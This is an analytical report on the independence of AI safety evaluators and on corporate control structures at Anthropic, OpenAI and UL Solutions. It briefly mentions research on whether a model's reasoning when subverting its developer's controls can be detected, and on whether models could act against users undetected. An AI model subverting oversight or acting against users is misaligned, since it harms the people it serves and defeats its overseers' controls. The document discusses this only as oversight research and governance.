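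The safest way to comply would be to sell no monitoring to developers under evaluation. This would be expensive, because the largest AI developers are also heavy users of coding agents. The evaluator would also still have a financial interest in its findings. Customers will pay more for a monitor if they think AI agents are dangerous, so an alarming report could raise sales to companies it doesn't evaluate.

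Other findings could lower them. In its current work at OpenAI, Apollo is assessing whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developer's controls. If nobody could, customers may doubt every product that looks for warning signs in what an agent writes, perhaps including Watcher. Apollo would therefore have a commercial interest in the result even if OpenAI never bought Watcher, and the letter's rule would not cover that interest. An evaluator that sells monitors should let someone else assess whether monitoring works, even if it complies with the letter's wording.

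Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen assessors with closer commercial ties than the letter seems to allow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. The blog post *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and that Accenture also buys Anthropic's coding tool and helps other businesses adopt its models. Unlike small nonprofits, Accenture has the staff to examine a large company, but it would lose revenue if a report scared those businesses away.

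Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, studies the internal workings of AI models and will use its own commercial platform for the assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but prohibits only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. A rival could therefore control the evaluator without breaking that rule. He does not suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

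OpenAI has a possible tie to Goodfire as well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that has had one such offer may hope for another. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings deserve less weight than those of an independent audit.

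### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The letter responded to a promise several AI companies had just made to host outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to doing so and proposed that every developer of the most advanced models do the same. He named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

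The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would decide what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

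Two of METR's publications show how such rights work in practice. On 20 October it released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. According to the review, METR worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

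The written terms had improved, but Anthropic used its redaction rights far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The October review probably contained fewer secrets because it had drawn only on Anthropic's report. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which conclusions depended on them.

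METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, partly disagreed with the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is modest evidence of independence, because an evaluator beholden to Anthropic could easily have agreed with it.

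Redaction makes the evaluator's independence more important. When the company has removed most of the evidence from a report, readers can't check the reasoning and can only decide whether to trust the people who saw the evidence. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a small bias could have affected which one METR preferred.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an evaluator waits three months to publish a flaw and the developer replaces its model every three months, few people will still be using the model by the time the public learns of the flaw.

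The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from one engineer's careless remark, but it also gives the company a say over what may be the most candid evidence.

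Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. If that model behaved badly and the released ones did not, the public report would contain only the favorable results. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle.

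Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that the company invited them voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has also said OpenAI narrowed Apollo's project. These limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to keep quiet about such limits, so it is encouraging that Apollo disclosed them.

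Bank examiners have powers that no embedded evaluator has. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, quotes her as saying that evaluators whom a company selects and can ignore look like an internal compliance department. She conceded that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse examiners of growing too close to the banks. Legal powers would therefore help evaluators but would not remove the conflicts that come from working beside the same people every day.

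### Job offers, friendships and donors' shares

Critics of METR think it is too close to Anthropic for any contract to fix the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges answers no. The essay, published a month before METR's team moved in, begins with METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR has also worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar friendships would have to withdraw from an audit.

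The comparison is fair, but the accountant's rule would be hard to apply. The people who know how to test advanced AI models have mostly studied and worked together, and a rule against all friendships would exclude many of the best evaluators. A narrower rule could bar anyone from evaluating the work of a partner, relative, housemate or recent close colleague. Evaluators could also have someone outside their circle of friends review a draft before the company sees it.

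Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people, because METR has told the press that it employs about 35 and few of them seem to work on evaluations. METR now lists 25 technical staff on its website, and the six at Anthropic would be about a quarter of them. That is a larger commitment than Gyges expected, though still a tiny team for a company with thousands of employees. The six can examine a few important questions thoroughly, but they can't watch everything Anthropic does.

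Bak-Coleman is more concerned with job offers. He found that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company's research. On the AEF-1 checklist, METR answered that no evaluator was working for Anthropic at the same time. This was accurate because the checklist covers only current work. METR disclosed the job talks on the same page, but an organization with lower standards could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

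The checklist also doesn't cover recent jobs. A METR researcher who had left OpenAI contributed to a report that evaluated it, and a co-author of a Transluce report on a group of models, including one from OpenAI, had earlier consulted for the company. Neither case shows bias, and people who have worked at a developer often know where to look for problems. But disclosing recent work takes almost no effort. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months, and Bak-Coleman sees no reason for AI evaluators to do less.

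Job discussions with developers need a stronger rule. If an evaluator earns $200,000 and a developer offers $800,000, the evaluator stands to gain $600,000 a year by staying on good terms with the company. Staff should immediately report any approach from a developer about a job, and leave the evaluation if they want to pursue the job. They could also agree not to join a company for six months after evaluating it, though this would be hard to enforce in California. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

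The hardest conflict to remove comes from donors who own shares in AI companies. Gyges traces METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large donor whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR separated in 2023. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

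METR could survive without the $10 million. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The $10 million is 14 percent of that total if it was included, or 12 percent of the two combined if it wasn't. Readers can't trace this money for themselves, because METR's published list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though it also mentions "many others".

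Other donors on the list have ties to Anthropic that Gyges didn't mention. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. METR's ban on gifts from Anthropic employees doesn't apply to either man. Under that ban, an outside investor with $100 million of Anthropic shares can donate to METR even though an Anthropic engineer with $100,000 of shares can't.

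These donors gave to METR because they worry about AI, and nobody has produced evidence that any of them asked for a favourable report. They may be especially keen to avoid false reassurance. Still, an institute's staff can guess what would upset a major donor without being told. The ties could also distort findings about Anthropic's rivals.

METR has answered Gyges mainly through its policy. It calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority, and promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in each report. It also regards its refusal of AI companies' money as crucial to its independence. When Bak-Coleman criticised the AI Evaluator Forum's own ties to the industry, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1, which he found lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Disclosure is a reasonable way to handle a friendship or a past job,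 because readers can weigh it once they know about it. But the evaluators still disclose too little about their donors for readers to weigh those ties.

An evaluator that refused every donor with AI shares would remove the conflict but might have to close, since much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from people who made their money in technology. It could instead ask any donor who provides more than 5 percent of its budget which AI developers they own shares in and roughly how much the shares are worth. For a nonprofit that spends $20 million a year, the rule would apply to donors who give more than $1 million a year. The evaluator should publish the answers in each report on those developers or their competitors, and decline gifts from donors who won't answer.

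## Keeping control of a company after it outgrows its parent

An institution that keeps shares in a growing company may want a say in how the company behaves. A share normally gives its owner both a claim on profits and a vote, but lawyers can separate the two. A nonprofit that owns a small part of a company can then choose the company's directors, and a group with almost no money at stake can block a sale. An AI safety institute might want control to stop its spinout from dropping safety work for something more profitable. But an institute that keeps shares to stay in control also has a reason to protect the company, which creates a conflict of interest if it tests the company's products or writes rules for them.

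### How 12 percent of the shares can carry most of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its parent institute owns 12 of them. If every share carries one vote, the institute has 12 percent of the votes. If the institute's shares carry ten votes each, it has 120 votes to the other shareholders' 88, or 57.7 percent of the total. That is enough to elect the directors, though the institute still receives only 12 percent of any dividend.

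Later funding rounds reduce this majority. If the company sells 25 new one-vote shares, the institute owns 9.6 percent of the company and has 51.5 percent of the votes (120 of 233). If the company sells ten more, the institute has 49.4 percent of the votes and can be outvoted. With ten-vote shares, an owner keeps a majority of the votes only while it holds more than one eleventh of all the shares, or about 9.1 percent.

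The institute loses votes faster when it sells its own shares, because high-vote shares usually become ordinary ones when an outsider buys them. If it sold three of its original 12, it would have 90 votes and everyone else would have 91. An institute in this position can't keep control if it sells at every opportunity to reduce its conflict of interest.

An institute should ask for high-vote shares when the company is founded, because if it asks later, existing investors would have to give up some of their own voting power. Investors may insist that the extra votes expire on a fixed date or when the institute's holding falls below a set level.

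### Other ways to keep control

A parent can negotiate the right to appoint some directors even if it owns few shares. Investors accept this more readily because a minority of directors can't decide anything alone. The appointed directors owe their duty to the company and all its shareholders, so the parent can't simply tell them how to vote. The company can also weaken the right by enlarging its board, as could happen with Apollo's mission seats. The parent should therefore ask for a limit on the board's size.

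A veto share, also known as a golden share, lets its holder block certain decisions but not make any. The company's charter lists the decisions that need the holder's consent, such as changing the company's purpose or selling it. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s. A veto share suits an institute that has sold its other shares, because the veto gives it no financial stake in the company's success. But the directors can exploit gaps in the list. If they need consent to sell the company but not to license all its software to a rival, they can achieve almost the same result without consent. The list must also cover changes to the veto itself, or the other shareholders could vote to remove it.

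A purpose trust holds voting shares to pursue a stated goal. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as the founder's grandchildren, can sue trustees for neglecting them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founding document must give someone else the power to enforce it. If only the company can sue, trustees who let the company do whatever it likes are unlikely to be sued.

The duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit with a public purpose gives a parent the least control. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* points out that the board itself decides how to weigh competing interests and what to report about benefits and harms. A stock-market listing lets many more investors sue, because Delaware then accepts $2 million worth of shares instead of the usual 2 percent, and $2 million is only 0.04 percent of a $5 billion company. A nonprofit that has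 sold all its shares can't sue at all, and the remaining investors are more likely to complain about low profits than about neglected safety. Shareholders can also vote to turn a PBC into an ordinary company, usually by a simple majority.

### Underwriters Laboratories

The closest precedent for an AI safety nonprofit with a large testing company is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the United States in 1894. It later moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit subsidiary. Underwriters Laboratories (2022) announced that it would spend $1.8 billion in special dividends from that subsidiary on safety research and a second nonprofit to write safety standards.

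The research nonprofit, now called UL Research Institutes, has ultimate control as the sole member of the standards nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement. The standards nonprofit holds the shares in the testing company, UL Solutions. The company had revenue of nearly $3.1 billion in 2025, and its customers include manufacturers that want to put the UL safety mark on their products.

UL Solutions joined the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement (2024) reported that it received $1.03 billion after fees for 19.4 percent of its holding, and that it would spend all the money on standards, advocacy and its sister organisation's research. UL Solutions announced further sales by the nonprofit that September and in December 2025. In November 2026, the company agreed to buy back another 1.6 million shares from the nonprofit for about $130 million, according to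 EconoTimes' *UL Solutions Agrees to Buy Worldly in $350 Million Enterprise-Value Deal*. They expected to complete the purchase on 19 November.

| Sale | Shares sold | Price per share | Shares left | Part of company owned | Votes | Value of remaining shares at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 38.9m | $28 | 161.1m | 81% | 98% | $4.5bn |
| September 2024 | 23.0m | $49 | 138.1m | 69% | 96% | $6.8bn |
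| December 2025 | 14.4m | $78 | 123.8m | 62% | 94% | $9.7bn |
| November 2026 | 1.6m | about $79 | 122.1m | 61% | 94% | $9.7bn |

The 2024 percentages are approximate because they are based on an assumed total of 200 million company shares, the number the nonprofit must have held before the listing. The last row uses the number of shares other investors held in March 2026.

The nonprofit has sold 39 percent of its original shares for about $3.5 billion before fees, but it has given up only about 6 percent of the votes because each of its remaining shares carries ten votes. Its financial exposure has still grown. Its remaining shares are worth $9.7 billion, while its whole original holding was worth $5.6 billion at the listing price. A 10 percent fall in the share price would now cost it almost as much as it raised in the listing.

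UL Solutions' April 2026 *Proxy Statement* describes the nonprofit's other powers. The nonprofit can nominate four of the 12 directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written consent to merge, enter a major new line of business, enlarge the board beyond 15 directors, or appoint a new chief executive. These consent rights work much like a veto share, but the nonprofit keeps them only while it has at least 25 percent of the votes.

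Some of its powers will shrink on 16 April 2031, or earlier if it holds fewer than about 56.4 million ten-vote shares. After that, it can nominate two directors if it has at least 20 percent of the votes, and one if it has at least 10 percent. Even if each of its shares carried only one vote by then, its current shares would give it about 61 percent of the votes.

The nonprofit could therefore sell another 65 million shares, worth about $5 billion, before reaching the lower limit on its holding. It would then own about 28 percent of the company but still have about 80 percent of the votes. Selling that many shares quickly would probably push down the price, but the nonprofit does not need to keep so many shares to protect its mission.

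### When a standards writer owns the tester

UL Standards & Engagement is a nonprofit that writes standards and owns most of a company that sells the tests those standards can require. It has developed nearly 1,700 standards and guidance documents since 1903, for products from fire doors to autonomous vehicles. A standard can specify what a manufacturer must test, how often and by what method.

UL Solutions paid $22 million in 2025 for access to the library of standards. That is a normal commercial payment, and the nonprofit's shares in the company matter much more. Suppose the nonprofit is deciding whether makers of home batteries must repeat a fire test every year. If investors expected the extra testing to raise UL Solutions' value by 1 percent, the nonprofit's shares would gain about $97 million, more than four times the 2025 payment.

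The nonprofit might be tempted to require too much testing, or to choose methods for which UL Solutions already has the equipment. Manufacturers would pass on the cost of the extra testing, and small ones might be unable to pay it. The nonprofit might also resist adopting a cheaper test from another laboratory if it made one of the company's services unnecessary. None of the documents cited here describes a standard that the nonprofit distorted to help the company. Outside experts help write the standards, and rival laboratories can test products against them, which makes it harder to favour UL Solutions.

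The organisations' boards overlap heavily. James Shannon, who chairs UL Solutions, and Elisabeth Tørstad, another of its directors, sit on the boards of both nonprofits. The other two directors whom the standards nonprofit nominated, James Dollive and George Williams, are trustees of the research nonprofit. All four own shares in UL Solutions or will soon receive some. Dollive's are worth about $6 million at the November 2026 price, and the other three hold between $700,000 and $1.3 million each. UL Solutions classifies all four as independent directors, but that classification concerns their relationship with the company and does not establish that they are independent when they act for the nonprofits.

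The company has some useful safeguards. Its audit committee reviews large deals with the nonprofits and asks whether a stranger would have got similar terms. The standards nonprofit nominated none of the committee's five members. The eight directors the nonprofit did not nominate also meet without its four nominees. But most existing agreements between the company and the nonprofits predate the review policy. These safeguards also mainly protect the company's other investors. A manufacturer worried about a biased standard would want similar protection at the nonprofit, starting with board members who own no UL Solutions shares.

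The three organisations also share a name, which the company, UL Solutions, owns. It lets the nonprofits use the UL trademarks free of charge for research and standards. If a scandal damaged the testing business, the research and standards bodies would suffer too. A safety institute should keep its own name and make the company choose a different one.

These questions already apply to AI, because UL Solutions began selling AI safety certification in 2025. An AI institute that copied this structure could write the standard for monitoring coding agents while its company charged developers to certify their monitors. It would do better to put its shares in the company in a separate endowment whose board has no role in standards. The proceeds from share sales could also replace much of the income from the company. If UL's nonprofits invested $3 billion, they could spend 4 percent of it, or $120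 million, each year, whatever happened to UL Solutions.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vehicle

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a new company outside any nonprofit, so there was no parent institution whose interests needed protecting. But Anthropic uses two control devices that a spinout could copy.

The first is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds a special class of shares that lets its five voting trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. The number was to rise from one director to a majority of the board as time passed or the company raised more money. The shares have very little financial value, so the trustees wouldn't lose much money on them by slowing the company down.

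Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company about appointments. They can request information from Anthropic, which may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public can't enforce it, although the trust exists to benefit humanity.

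A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe that protects shareholders' interests. The required majority grows over time, but the trustees still can't be sure of keeping their powers in a serious dispute with investors. An institution that wanted stronger protection would have to require the trustees' consent to any change, though investors might then pay less for their shares or refuse to buy them.

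The second device appeared in Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report based on a copy of the filing, describes a new company whose initial members will be the seven founders. It will hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, and a majority of the founders will decide how to cast them. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. If the percentage is fixed, the founders will keep it however many shares Anthropic sells, whereas ten-vote shares carry a smaller percentage of the vote after each new sale.

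The trust will elect four of the seven directors after the listing. The founders' share and the ordinary shares will together elect the other three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. With 50.1 percent, the founders can presumably choose all three, so ordinary investors cannot elect anyone without them. The filing warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

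The trust and the founders' vehicle deal with different problems. The trust gives control of a majority of the board to people whose votes carry almost no financial claim. The vehicle protects the founders from outside investors but does nothing about the founders' interests as executives and shareholders. An AI safety nonprofit that wants to keep a spinout true to its purpose should copy the trust rather than the vehicle. The nonprofit would also need to stop the company from choosing the first trustees.

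### Whether these structures hold under financial pressure

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that a company's legal structure can protect its mission. The AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies, published her report, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). She compares three developers with different structures, examining their conduct and the legal means of enforcing their missions. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits and then to a PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of their financial interests.

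Her explanation is that advanced AI costs so much that every developer must keep raising money. She cites Anthropic's filing, which shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A trust can choose directors, but those directors still have to pay for computing power. If investors will fund only fast growth, even directors who care only about safety may decide the company has to grow.

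The comparison is useful because the three companies behave alike in important ways despite their different structures. But three companies are too few to isolate the effect of structure, and all three compete in the same market. Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary company, and their structures may have prevented something worse. It is also hard to identify decisions that put money ahead of the mission. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe they can lead on safety only if they also succeed commercially. On that view, almost any profitable decision can serve the mission, so the company's behaviour is weak evidence for either side.

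*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies may have limited shareholders' power when other groups are a bigger threat to the companies' missions. Suppose a trust controls the board of a company with 100 engineers and decides to delay a product. If 70 of the engineers threaten to leave for a competitor, the trustees may have to back down even though nobody can outvote them, because special voting shares can't stop them from leaving.

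Fried and Reiter (2026) have nearly the opposite concern in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors, then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept authority over the company's social mission. In 2022 that board sued Unilever over the sale of the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel. Investors who expect a similar fight have reason to demand better terms at the start or try to remove the controls later.

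The best evidence that nonprofit control can last comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control several large companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk holds about 28 percent of the shares but about 77 percent of the votes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three co-authors, found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed foundation-owned companies performed about as well financially as their competitors.

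This research shows that a company can prosper for generations without profit-seeking owners in control. It does not measure whether the companies kept to a public mission when doing so cost them money. Founders may also be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already strong, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is. A slow-growing brewery can pay for new equipment from its profits, but an AI developer may need billions of dollars from outsiders every year, so the Danish record is probably a better guide for a monitoring company with modest costs than for a developer of advanced models.

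Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. UL's overlapping boards provide less of this separation. A parent that wants to keep control should use it to choose good directors and block a few specified decisions, and leave the rest to the company.

### Choosing between control and independence

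Suppose an institute with a $10 million annual budget owns 12 percent of a company worth $500 million, and its shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. Its stake is worth $60 million, six times its annual budget. To keep a majority of the votes, the institute must hold more than 9.1 percent of the company, a stake worth about $45 million. A critical report that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost the institute $4.5 million on that stake. If the institute had capped its holding at $5 million, it would own 1 percent of the company and have about 9 percent of the votes.

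Giving the institute's shares extra votes wouldn't solve this. If each of its shares carried 100 votes and every other share carried one, the institute could hold just over half the votes with 1 percent of the shares, and its financial conflict would be small. But it would still appoint the company's directors, and outsiders would reasonably doubt its tests of a company it ran. Giving up all its shares and votes would restore its independence, but it could then do nothing if the company started selling tools that made AI more dangerous.

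A separate trust can preserve some control without this conflict. The institute would sell its shares or give them to an unrelated charity, and the trust would be able to appoint one or two directors and veto changes to the company's purpose. The trustees should not own shares in the company or work for either the company or the institute. The institute could help choose the first trustees but should have no power to replace them. It would have to accept that they might make decisions it disliked.

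Whether even this much control is worthwhile depends on how much harm the company could do without it. If a company that sells monitoring software loses interest in safety, its customers can buy from someone else, so the institute should normally sell its shares and give up control. A developer of advanced models could do much more harm by abandoning its mission, which is the main argument for the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint and remove the directors of the company it created. An institution that keeps such power should leave safety tests of the company to evaluators it neither funds nor governs.

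## OpenAI: a nonprofit and the company it created

OpenAI is the largest test so far of whether a nonprofit can control a company it created. It began as a charity in 2015, moved its research into a subsidiary in 2019, and proposed giving up control in 2024. The nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation and owns about a quarter of its shares. Each arrangement came with safeguards against conflicts of interest, and most of those safeguards have since been challenged.

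### The charity and its subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI has said it received only about $130 million in donations. Musk contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018.

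In March 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees, and most of the staff moved there. OpenAI argued that it would need billions of dollars to buy computing power and hire researchers whom large companies also wanted. The argument was strong. Microsoft alone invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times what donors ever gave.

To protect the mission, OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the subsidiary. Directors with stakes could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

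These rules covered directors' stakes in OpenAI but not their other interests. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and Microsoft when Microsoft first invested. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he held large stakes in companies that could do business with it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in 2026, values these stakes at more than $2 billion across about nine companies. It also describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Their shareholdings alone do not show that OpenAI paid too much. To judge that, an outsider would need to know who negotiated the contract and whether the three men stayed out of it.

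Moving the staff also weakened the nonprofit, and no voting rule could fix that. The directors could still overrule the company, but nearly everyone who understood the technology now worked there, and many owned part of it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was supplying its computing power. On 17 November four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four were outside directors with no equity in OpenAI, so the board was as free of financial conflicts as its rules intended.

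Many employees had a financial stake in the outcome, because Altman's dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July.

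Money was probably not the employees' only motive, since many admired Altman and the board had told them very little. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for the new board and found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so the findings are hard to judge, as are those of Memorial Sloan Kettering's unpublished review.

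The nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive through the crisis, but the directors could not use it against a united staff who could move to Microsoft. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much of their work there, and the directors would have controlled a company with few people in it.

### The attempt to give up control

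In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on causes such as health and education. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, pointed out that this would leave the nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

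OpenAI again argued that it needed capital, and that investors providing money on this scale wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure. But the charity was about to negotiate the price of its most valuable asset with a company run by one of its own directors. Its board also had a reason to protect the funding that depended on the deal.

The safeguard that worked came from outside OpenAI, from the attorney general of Delaware, who represents a charity's intended beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, that means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024, after news of the recapitalization plan but before OpenAI announced it. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, and worked with California's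 attorney general, Rob Bonta.

OpenAI also faced pressure from others. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that it had changed its plan and that the nonprofit would stay in control. It replied to the petition on 15 May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), saying that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

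Jennings credits this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. She has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also named its discussions with them as a reason. OpenAI's board had been willing to propose the December plan, and no internal safeguard seems likely to have stopped it.

### The 2025 terms

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. It turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, removed the profit caps and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

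It is easy to mistake the 26 percent for the size of the Foundation's vote:

| Owner | Share of the company, October 2025 | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | All |
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | None |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds these shares. It can also remove directors, though the agreement does not describe that power as "sole", which leaves open whether other shareholders can remove them too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares.

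The Foundation's ownership can therefore fall without reducing its control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent, according to an update by Not For Private Gain (2026). The Foundation could still appoint every director. It would keep this power even if it sold all its ordinary shares, whereas the nonprofit that controls UL Solutions would lose its rights if it sold too many shares.

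The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in the shares' rights. The agreement gives the attorney general no explicit veto, but the notice period allows enough time to prepare a lawsuit.

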